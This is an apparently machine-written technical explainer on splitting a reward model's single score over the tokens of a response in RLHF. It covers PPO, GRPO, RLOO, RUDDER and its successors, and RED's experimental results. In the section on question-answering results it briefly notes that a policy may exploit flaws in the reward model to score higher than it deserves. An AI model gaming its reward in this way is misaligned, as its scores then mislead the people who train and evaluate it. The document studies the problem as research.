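# Redistributing a reward model's score over the tokens of a response

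## One score for a whole response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would pick. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives one score to a prompt and a complete response, but the language model writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training has to use that one score to raise or lower the probability of every token the model chose, which means 500 adjustments for a 500-token response.

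Several methods split the score over the tokens without further human labels. Some set each token's share based on how the score changes as the response grows. Others use the reward model's attention weights, Shapley values (from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff), gradients, or the effect of swapping one token for another. Judging any of these methods requires some concepts from reinforcement learning.

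### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Text generation fits this scheme closely, with the language model as the policy. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the state before token $t$ as the prompt plus everything written so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and the action as the next token $y_t$. The new state is the old one with the chosen token appended, so the transition between states is deterministic.

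An episode is one response, which ends when the model writes an end-of-sequence token or hits a length limit. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) sets $\gamma = 1$, and most later work on RLHF does the same, so a reward counts equally wherever it falls in the response.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of possible states at $50257^{512}$ in its experiments with GPT-2, a small model by current standards. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, and the calculation assumes a window of 512 tokens. Beyond the prompt and the first few tokens, training almost never visits the same state twice.

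*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that one can also treat the whole response as a single action. This makes the problem a "bandit", with one choice, one payoff and no intermediate states. A single payoff at the end fits this coarser description well, but it causes problems when each token is treated as a separate action.

### Where the score comes from

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small linear head that outputs one number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this design, and Stiennon's team at OpenAI kept it.

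The training data are comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model then ties the two scores in a pair to the probability that a person picks the first response:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

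A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected.

That formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. The zero point is therefore a convention, and a score of 3 and a score of 103 can express exactly the same preferences. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The choice of zero point matters when a score is split over tokens,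 because a rule that gives each token a percentage of the score also gives it that percentage of an arbitrary offset.

The head reads the model's internal state at the last token, the only position in a left-to-right model whose state can reflect the whole text. It can also be applied at earlier positions, but the loss never trains it there. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) printed the outputs for one summary, which were −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. In all the responses and reward models they examined, the outputs before the end were almost always negative, and they regard only the last one as valid.

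Even the last score is a rough measure. Their largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, agreed with the human choice on about 69% of the validation comparisons. Any split of the score over the tokens also divides up its errors.

(Some reward models do score the parts of a response. A process reward model, as Lambert describes it, outputs a score at every step of a chain of reasoning, but it needs labels for the steps. The appeal of splitting an ordinary score is that it needs none.)

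### The terminal reward and the KL penalty

In the usual arrangement, the terminal reward, the whole score arrives at the last token and every other token gets zero from the reward model. One more term does arrive at every token. Left to itself, the policy would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for moving away from a fixed reference model, normally the model that RLHF started from. This is the KL penalty. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, write the full reward at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens in this form:

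$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(x,y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ scales the KL penalty (0.05 in Huang and colleagues' experiments). The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. In one response the team logged, the final token received a score of 4.50 and all the other rewards were KL penalties.

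Because of the KL term, the reward is not exactly zero before the end of the response. But Chan and colleagues observe that this term only regularises and gives no information about how to raise the score. The worked examples below leave it out.

A response that reaches the length limit has no end-of-sequence token, and the reward model wasn't trained to score it, so developers set its reward by hand. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) assigns such responses a large negative reward, for example −10.

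### PPO and its critic

In the early years of RLHF, proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm for the last stage, and most of the splitting methods can be added to it. Like every policy-gradient method, PPO samples responses from the current policy and changes the log-probability of each token in proportion to some weight.

One candidate is the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from a given token to the end of the response. Suppose a reward model gives the film review "slow but moving" a score of 3, and each word is one token. Under the terminal reward, the three words get rewards of 0, 0 and 3, so the reward-to-go is 3 at every word, and training reinforces "slow" as much as "moving".

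A better weight is the advantage, which measures how much better a chosen token turned out than the average expected at that point. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as

$$A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the expected reward-to-go from the prefix $s_t$ and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the expected reward-to-go once the policy has committed to $y_t$. With this weight, tokens that beat the policy's average become likelier and the rest become less likely, and the updates have close to the lowest variance possible.

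$V$ is unknown, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. In Stiennon et al.'s summarisation work, the critic was as large as the policy and started from the reward model's parameters. Unlike the reward model, the critic learns to give a meaningful output at every token of the response.

PPO combines the critic's predictions with the observed rewards through generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The building block is the residual

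$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is the reward just received plus the change in the critic's prediction. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, and $V$ is 0. The advantage estimate adds up the residuals from token $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

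The formula uses $\gamma = 1$. At $\lambda = 0$, only the token's own residual counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward-to-go minus $V(s_t)$.

In the film review, suppose the critic predicts 1 from the prompt alone, 0 after "slow" and 2 after "slow but". The residuals are then $0+0-1=-1$ for "slow", $0+2-0=2$ for "but" and $3+0-2=1$ for "moving". With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages equal these residuals, so training makes "slow" less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are 2, 3 and 1, so training makes "slow" more likely. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives about 1.80, 2.95 and 1. The section on PPO discusses how much this choice matters in practice.

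The reward at both "slow" and "but" is zero, so the residual at each word is just the change in the critic's prediction. PPO with a terminal reward therefore already distributes credit over tokens, and the distribution is as good as the critic. Splitting the score puts nonzero values into $r_t$, so the critic is no longer the only source of differences between tokens.

PPO is "proximal" because it discourages large changes to the policy in each update. The algorithm divides a token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once that ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours (below 0.8 or above 1.2 in Huang's settings), the token stops contributing to the update.

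### GRPO and RLOO, which need no critic

A critic as big as the policy uses a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) adds that when only the last token carries a score, it may be hard to train a critic that is accurate at each token. The paper proposes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Each response's normalized score becomes the advantage of every token in it. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss.

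REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is a close relative. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought it to RLHF. From the score of each of $k$ responses it subtracts the average score of the others:

$$\hat{A}_{(i)} = R_{(i)} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_{(j)}$$

where $R$ includes the KL penalty for the whole response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this estimate of the advantage is unbiased.

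Suppose the policy samples two more film reviews for the same prompt, with scores of 1 and −1. RLOO gives "slow but moving" an advantage of $3 - 0 = 3$. GRPO gives it $(3-1)/1.63$, or about 1.2. Each method gives "slow", "but" and "moving" the same advantage. RLOO treats the response as one action, which is equivalent to weighting every token equally because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

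### Why a late reward is hard to trace

In reinforcement learning, working out which actions produced a delayed reward is called the credit assignment problem. When a response gets only one score at the end, training makes a good sentence in a bad response less likely and a factual error in a good response more likely. These errors average out over many samples, because harmful tokens appear more often in low-scoring responses than in high-scoring ones, but the averaging is slow. Schulman and colleagues explain that the variance of the update grows with the length of the episode, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. As a rough illustration, if 500 tokens contributed independently and equally to the variation in scores, each token would account for 0.2% of that variation, and the other 99.8% would be noise in any estimate of its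 effect.

Responses have also grown longer. According to Zhang, a typical response in early RLHF was around 500 tokens, while responses to hard competition mathematics problems run from 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that high variance is much less of a threat in RLHF than for an agent that starts from scratch, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. They also argue that modelling rewards for partial responses is unnecessary, since people only judged complete responses and there are no true rewards for partial ones. In their experiments, the most basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. This result seriously challenges the idea of token rewards, at least for responses of the length they tested. Zhang partly agrees, describing the use of the same advantage for every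 token as "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

In *DeepSeekMath*, however, GRPO with a reward for each reasoning step beat GRPO with one reward at the end, on two mathematics benchmarks and a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Those step rewards came from a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, unlike an ordinary reward model. The experiment therefore suggests that good fine-grained rewards help, but it doesn't show whether dividing up a single score can produce them.

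### Splitting the score

A redistribution, or split, is a rule that turns the response's single score into a reward $\tilde r_t$ for each token. Two properties of a split will be important.

A split is conserving if its token rewards add up to the original score, or to that score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The allowance for $c(x)$ is harmless, since it shifts all responses to a prompt equally and Bradley–Terry training leaves that shift undetermined anyway.

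A split is causal if each token's reward depends only on the prompt, the earlier tokens and the token itself, and non-causal if any token's reward also depends on later tokens. Non-causal splits are easy to compute because the response is complete by the time the reward model runs. However, they make it harder to tell whether the split leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which a separate section covers.

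To compare splits by hand, one needs to know how the reward model scores parts of a response as well as the whole. Here is the full table for the film review, with every number made up:

| Units present | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (empty) | 0 |
| A | slow | −2 |
| B | but | 0 |
| C | moving | 2 |
| A, B | slow but | −1 |
| A, C | slow moving | 1 |
| B, C | but moving | 2 |
| A, B, C | slow but moving | 3 |

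The scores of the single words add up to 0, while the full review scores 3. The difference comes from how the words combine. The word "but" scores 0 alone, yet putting it between the other two raises the score from 1 to 3. It isn't obvious how much of the 3 to credit to "but", and the following sections use this same table to work out the answer under each rule.

The terminal reward is itself a split, (0, 0, 3). It is conserving, and it is also causal because only the last word has a reward and all the other words come before it.

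The simplest alternative is the uniform split, which gives every token an equal share, here (1, 1, 1). Chan and colleagues included it in their experiments as a baseline, with the total per response held constant. It contains no information about which word was responsible for the score, but it changes when the reward arrives. The reward-to-go therefore falls from 3 to 2 to 1 along the review, whereas with the terminal reward it stays at 3. This makes the uniform split a useful control. If a more sophisticated split beats the terminal reward but not the uniform split, its token scores have probably added little.

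The uniform split is also non-causal, because a token's reward depends on the tokens that come after it. Suppose the policy had ended the review with "dull", and the reward model had scored "slow but dull" at −3. The reward for "slow" would then have been −1 instead of 1, though the policy chose that word in the same state.

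## Return decomposition in earlier reinforcement learning

The idea of splitting a late reward over many steps predates RLHF. In games and simulated robotics, an agent may act for hundreds of steps before it receives a reward, and researchers looked for ways to reward it earlier. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed a theory for doing this. The name stands for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", where the return is the total reward of an episode.

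The theory starts from two standard ways of estimating an action value $Q$, both of which work poorly when rewards are delayed. Monte Carlo methods average the returns that followed an action, so every random event between the action and the reward adds noise. Temporal-difference (TD) methods move each estimate towards the next reward plus the next estimate, so a late reward is slow to affect the estimates for earlier actions. The paper proves that the number of updates a TD method needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay.

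RUDDER redistributes reward so that the expected future reward is zero. The paper gives the example of a watchmaker who wants to know whether repairing a certain brand of watch is profitable. The watchmaker knows the sale price, but not the costs of repair and delivery. If the watchmaker records the brand's average delivery cost at the time of repair, no expected cost remains for later, and the watchmaker can find the answer by averaging the repair entries.

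### How RUDDER splits a return

RUDDER trains a recurrent network, an LSTM, on completed episodes. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. After each step $t$ it outputs a prediction $g_t$ of the episode's final return, and the step's reward is the change in that prediction:

$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad g_0 = 0$$

These rewards add up to the last prediction, $g_T$, which may differ from the actual return $R$. RUDDER therefore adds the error, $R - g_T$, as an extra reward at the end. In some experiments, the error was spread evenly over all steps instead. With either correction, the redistributed rewards sum to $R$, however bad the predictions are.

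In the film review, suppose the network predicts 0 after "slow", 2 after "slow but" and 2.5 after the full review, which scores 3. The three words get 0, 2 and 0.5, and a final correction of 0.5 brings the total to 3.

The early predictions matter as much as the last one, so the network has to be trained on them too. For Atari games, the main loss was the squared error at the last step, and a second loss, with a tenth of the weight, penalised the error at every step. Another term trained the network to predict its own output ten steps later, which pushes credit towards the earliest step at which the outcome can be predicted.

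Later states can hide which earlier action caused a reward. Suppose an agent must pick up a key to open a treasure room, and every later state records that it holds the key. A network can then predict the reward from the last state alone and never learn that picking up the key mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they feed the network the differences between consecutive states, so the key appears only at the moment the agent takes it and the network has to remember it. Text already comes in this form, because the difference between one prefix and the next is the new token.

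### Return equivalence

In a Markov decision process, the reward at each step may depend only on the current state and action. A redistributed reward may also depend on what happened earlier or later in the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore define a sequence-Markov decision process (SDP), in which the transitions and the policy are still Markov but the reward doesn't have to be.

Two SDPs are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if every episode also has the same expected return in both. The central theorem is that return-equivalent SDPs have the same optimal policies. This follows directly from the definition, because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and each policy's expected return is the same in both SDPs.

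The terminal reward (0, 0, 3) and the uniform split (1, 1, 1) are strictly return-equivalent, as are any two splits that add up to the original score. Adding a constant for each prompt breaks this equality but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The paper similarly allows any strictly increasing function of the expected return.

The theorem holds even for absurd splits, such as a reward of 1,000 for the first word and −997 for the last, and it implies nothing about how quickly an algorithm finds the optimal policy. It also compares policies by their whole return, whereas an algorithm that uses only the next reward, or discounts later ones, maximises a different quantity. A later section examines whether methods for language models meet the theorem's conditions.

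### What makes a redistribution optimal

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step before the last, the expected sum of the remaining rewards is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k>t} \tilde r_k \;\middle|\; s_t, a_t\right] = 0$$

Their second theorem concerns redistributions that conserve the return and whose rewards depend only on the current and previous steps. Such a redistribution is optimal exactly when each expected reward is a difference of action values:

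$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t\right] = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$Q^\pi$ is defined for the original problem, where the whole reward arrives at the end, so it is the expected final return given the agent's latest state and action. By step $t$ the agent has collected $\tilde r_1 + \dots + \tilde r_t$. If its expected future reward is zero, this sum must equal the expected final return, $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$. The same holds one step earlier, and subtracting the two equations gives the formula.

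With an optimal redistribution, the value of an action is its expected immediate reward, which one can estimate by averaging. The sequential problem becomes a contextual bandit, with one choice and one reward in each situation. The advantages stay the same as in the original problem, so a policy-gradient method can weight each action by its immediate reward instead of the reward-to-go.

For text, the formula becomes simpler still. The next state is the old prefix plus the chosen token, so $Q(s_t, y_t)$ under the terminal reward equals $V(s_{t+1})$ for every token but the last, and the optimal reward after the first token is

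$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t) = A(s_t, y_t)$$

At the last token, the actual score replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. The optimal reward for a token is therefore its advantage, except that the first token also receives $V(s_1)$, the expected score for the prompt. In the film review example, the residuals in PPO were −1, 2 and 1. If the critic's predictions were exactly right, the optimal split would be (0, 2, 1), which differs from the residuals only by the 1 that the critic predicted from the prompt. A perfect split and a perfect critic would therefore give the policy the same information, and finding an optimal split is as hard as finding the advantages.

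Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that they first used an LSTM as a value function, or critic, and it failed. Early in an episode, the return is too uncertain to predict well. It is much easier to predict near the end, and prediction errors there trained the network to store key events from the beginning. RUDDER could then reward those events and solve the task while the early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as values.

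The optimality condition also holds for only one policy at a time. As the policy improves, the expected return after a given action changes, and so does the optimal reward for that action. RUDDER therefore has to keep retraining its predictor on new episodes.

### Differences, gradients and relevance

Taking differences between predictions is one form of what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call contribution analysis, which measures how much each step contributed to the predicted return. They contrast it with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. A step can contribute a lot to the predicted return even if changing it slightly would barely affect the prediction.

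They considered two alternatives to differences. Integrated gradients add up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Both can start from a single prediction for the whole episode, so they don't need a model that predicts well from partial episodes. But they use later information to credit earlier steps, so the resulting split is non-causal. The team expected this to add variance to the rewards and preferred differences.

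When rewards are differences between consecutive predictions, any erroneous change in the prediction becomes reward. If the prediction moves from 2.0 to 2.3 at a step where the true expected return doesn't change, that step gets an undeserved reward of 0.3. The paper argues that an LSTM limits this problem because its predictions change only when it stores something new, and because errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar and cancel in the difference. A feedforward network is more prone to such spurious rewards because it makes a new prediction from each state.

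### The experiments

One of the artificial tasks, The Choice, resembles the watchmaker's problem. The agent starts by choosing between two options, only one of which earns a bonus. It then moves at random through states that add to or subtract from the final reward. These contributions cancel out on average, but in any single episode they can obscure the bonus. The table gives the mean number of episodes each method needed to learn the right choice, over 100 trials.

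| Delay (steps) | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning (a TD method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed as the delay grew, while Monte Carlo went from about 3 times slower than RUDDER to 13 times slower. Monte Carlo is the closest counterpart to GRPO and RLOO, which also learn from complete returns.

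The team designed the tasks to expose the weaknesses of particular competing methods, though, so the results depend on which methods are compared. In another task, Trace-Back, only the first two moves affect the reward, which arrives at the end. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,000 to 1,200 episodes. The best variant of potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to the original rewards, needed about 36,000. But the paper leaves Monte Carlo out of this comparison and notes that it solves the task very fast.

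For a harder test, the team trained PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, running each version for 200 million frames with three random seeds. PPO with RUDDER learned faster than the baseline in 32 games and slower in 20. Its final score was higher in 29 games and lower in 23, a margin that could easily arise by chance if the two were equally good.

The gains were much larger in four games that the team picked out for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest and from 820 to 1,350 in Venture. But RUDDER lowered the score in Hero from 32,383 to 15,068, which the team attributed to spurious redistributed rewards, and in Qbert from 28,763 to 16,631, because the LSTM overfitted to the first levels.

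These losses occurred even though the Atari version had a safeguard. It computed one advantage from the original rewards and another from the redistributed rewards, then mixed them according to how well the LSTM predicted the return. If the final prediction was off by 2 or more on a scale from −10 to 10, the redistributed rewards had no influence.

### Later methods

RUDDER's LSTM needs many episodes to learn from, including some with high returns. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM with a technique that biologists use to compare proteins. The method turns a few successful demonstrations into sequences of events, lines them up to find the events they share, and builds a profile of the common strategy. After each step of a new episode, it scores how well the episode so far aligns with the profile. The step's reward is the change in that score, suitably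 scaled. A correction at the end again keeps the total reward equal to the original return.

In a small test where the agent has to fetch a key and open a chest, the two methods learned from 2, 5 or 10 episodes. Align-RUDDER gave the key events an above-average reward 96% of the time, compared with 46% for the LSTM. Align-RUDDER also learned to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft from ten demonstrations, though it succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts. The approach depends on successful episodes sharing a sequence of events, which is plausible for mining a diamond but less so for writing a good answer.

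*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) drops the predictor. It starts with the uniform split and sets a step's reward to its equal share of the return, averaged over all past episodes that contain the same action in the same state. The averaging makes the rewards informative. In the earlier example, the uniform split gave each word 1 in "slow but moving" and −1 in "slow but dull", which scored −3. Averaged over both reviews, "slow" and "but" get 0, "moving" gets 1 and "dull" gets −1.

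The averaged rewards for "slow but moving" add up to 1 instead of 3, so the method no longer conserves the return and the theorem on return equivalence doesn't apply. The method also relies on states recurring, which rarely happens in large problems. In those problems, Gangwani and colleagues use the single episode that contained the step and rely on the value network to generalise across similar states. Text almost never repeats a long prefix, so the uniform split that Chan and colleagues tested on language models involves no averaging either.

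Another line of work fits the step rewards by regression. A network assigns a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ to each step, and training makes the rewards in an episode add up to its return:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

This problem has many solutions, because each episode supplies one number for $T$ unknowns. For the two reviews, one exact solution gives 0 to each of "slow" and "but", 3 to "moving" and −3 to "dull". Another gives 1 to each of "slow", "but" and "moving", and −5 to "dull".

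Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, estimate the sum from $K$ randomly chosen steps, scaled up by $T/K$. They did this to save computation on long episodes, and they proved that sampling also adds a penalty on the variance of the rewards within an episode. Of the perfect fits to the two reviews, the one that gives the shared words 0 has the smallest penalty. When $K = T$, the penalty is zero and the method is the same as the original regression. When $K = 1$ and all episodes have the same length, the best solution is the averaged uniform split, which gives "moving" 1 and "dull" −1 as before. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the method as a trade-off between the complexity of the decomposition and the accuracy of the estimate.

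Ferret and colleagues used attention instead, in a method called SECRET (2019). They trained a transformer to predict the sign of the reward at each step of an episode. The model's attention weights indicate which earlier steps it draws on to predict a reward, and SECRET credits those steps accordingly. It then adds this credit to the original rewards through potential-based shaping.

### What changes for language models

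RUDDER's predictor has to be trained from scratch to predict an episode's return. RLHF already has such a predictor, because the reward model scores the whole response and that score is the return. The last prediction is therefore exact by construction and needs no correction. RED, the closest descendant of RUDDER in RLHF, runs the reward model on every prefix and gives each token the change in score.

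The reward model was not trained with RUDDER's second loss, which penalises errors at every step. Its score for a partial response is at best a rating of that fragment as a finished response, whereas RUDDER needs a prediction of the final score. In the running example, the reward model scores "slow but" at −1 because a review that stops there is a bad one. A correct prediction might well be 2 if the policy usually goes on to write something like "moving". The reward model's training also does nothing to keep its output steady from one token to the next, so some of the change in score may be the kind of fluctuation that hurt RUDDER in Hero.

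This failure affects RUDDER's two main theorems differently. The differences between successive prefix scores add up to the final score, minus any score for the bare prompt, even if the prefix scores are meaningless. Return equivalence therefore holds up to a constant for each prompt, and so does the guarantee about optimal policies. Faster learning depends on the other theorem, which requires the differences to track the current policy's action values. A frozen reward model can't do that reliably as the policy changes, even if it forecasts well at the start.

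Text has an advantage over most games because anyone can return to a prefix, sample several endings and score them. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the expected return from that prefix. Zhang treats critics and process reward models as proxies for credit unless someone calibrates them against continuations or interventions of this kind, and the same standard applies to prefix scores. The check takes a lot of computation, since every prefix needs its own set of sampled endings.

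## Splitting by the change in score from one prefix to the next

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024; published at EMNLP 2025), short for "reward redistribution", applies RUDDER's idea of rewarding changes in a prediction to RLHF. The method trains nothing new and adds very little computation.

Ordinarily, the reward model's scalar head reads only the internal state at the last token. RED applies the same head at every token, so a single run of the model yields a score for every prefix. Each token then earns the score after it minus the score before it:

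$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$$

In the film review, the prefix scores are 0 for the empty text, −2 for "slow", −1 for "slow but" and 3 for the whole review. RED therefore gives the three words rewards of −2, +1 and +4. The last word's reward exceeds the review's total score because the word also reverses the rest of the drop caused by "slow".

The split is causal, so "slow" would still have earned −2 if the review had ended with "dull".

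An earlier version of the paper, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, illustrates the idea with the question of whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes" and scores 0.80. "Yes" earns 0.40, and each of the other tokens earns between −0.02 and 0.10. This pattern is desirable because the first word answers the question and the rest mostly repeats it.

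### What the token rewards add up to

As the previous section noted, the differences add up to the final score minus the score for the bare prompt. Every prefix score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = r(x,y) - r(x,\varnothing)$$

The leftover $r(x,\varnothing)$ is zero in the film review. If it were 1, "slow" would get −3 and the total would be 2 instead of 3. RED is therefore a conserving split. A later section explains why the leftover doesn't change the optimal policy.

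RED can also be mixed with the terminal reward, an option that Li and colleagues took from Chan's team:

$$\hat r_t = \beta_c\,\tilde r_t + (1-\beta_c)\,r_t^{\text{terminal}}$$

Setting $\beta_c = 1$ gives pure RED, and $\beta_c = 0$ gives ordinary RLHF. At $\beta_c = 0.5$, the film review gets (−1, 0.5, 3.5). The total is $r(x,y) - \beta_c\, r(x,\varnothing)$, so the mixture is also conserving. Li and colleagues used $\beta_c = 1$ in most experiments and 0.5 for summarisation with their two newer base models. The usual KL penalty applies on top.

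### Question answering

The experiments used three base models, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each one, the team fine-tuned the model on good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), trained a reward model, and then ran PPO with the terminal reward and with RED. With LLaMA they also ran RLOO with each of the two rewards, sampling four responses per prompt. Another baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs and needs no reward model.

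The question-answering experiments used Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning used 5,000 prompts. The table gives the mean reward on test prompts and how often GPT-4 judged a method's response better or worse than the SFT model's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Base model | Method | Mean reward | GPT-4 wins | GPT-4 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
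| LLaMA | DPO | 1.940 | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA | PPO | 1.455 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA | PPO with RED | 3.475 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA | RLOO | −0.079 | 36.0% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA | RLOO with RED | 0.253 | 42.0% | 25.5% |
| LLaMA3 | DPO | 3.030 | 10.5% | 83.0% |
| LLaMA3 | PPO | 3.965 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| LLaMA3 | PPO with RED | 5.625 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | PPO | 4.155 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | PPO with RED | 4.504 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

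RED raised the mean reward in every pairing, but GPT-4's judgments were less consistent. With LLaMA, the margin of wins over losses rose from 2 points under PPO to 39 under RED. With LLaMA3 it rose only from 12.5 to 13, and with Qwen2.5 it fell from 6.5 to 5. In those two cases, RED produced more wins, more losses and fewer ties than PPO.

The team also had GPT-4 compare responses from PPO with and without RED. RED won 33% and lost 19.5% of these comparisons with LLaMA, and won 41% and lost 29% with LLaMA3. GPT-4 therefore preferred RED's responses, but by much less than the reward scores would lead one to expect. The mean scores for LLaMA differ by 2.02 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a response scoring 2.02 points higher than another will be preferred 88% of the time. GPT-4 preferred RED in 63% of the LLaMA comparisons that weren't ties.

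Some discrepancy is expected, because the policy was trained against the same reward model that scored the test responses. A higher score may partly reflect flaws in the reward model that the policy learned to exploit. RED may also have scored higher because it moved the policy further from the reference model. Li and colleagues report that the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply early in RED's training before levelling off. Across their runs, higher rewards generally went with larger divergence. Comparing the methods at equal divergence would show how much of the gain is due to better credit assignment.

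The prompt-only leftover seemed to matter more than the theory implies. Li and colleagues consider it helpful because it lowers the total for promising prompts and raises it for unpromising ones. To test this, they spread the prompt's score evenly over the response's tokens, which restores the total to the original score. The mean test reward with LLaMA fell from 3.475 to 2.772, a loss of about a third of RED's gain over PPO. On training prompts, however, the two versions scored almost the same, at 3.345 and 3.339. Since the difference appears only on test prompts, it could easily be variation between runs, and the paper reports no error bars for these averages.

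The RLOO result also looks weaker on training prompts, where plain RLOO averaged 1.264 and RLOO with RED averaged 0.298. On test prompts, RLOO with RED scored higher than plain RLOO.

### Summarisation

The second task was TL;DR, in which the model summarises Reddit posts. The reward model learned from 92,846 human comparisons.

| Base model | Mean reward, PPO | Mean reward, RED | GPT-4 wins, PPO | GPT-4 wins, RED |
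|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 61.5% | 67.0% |

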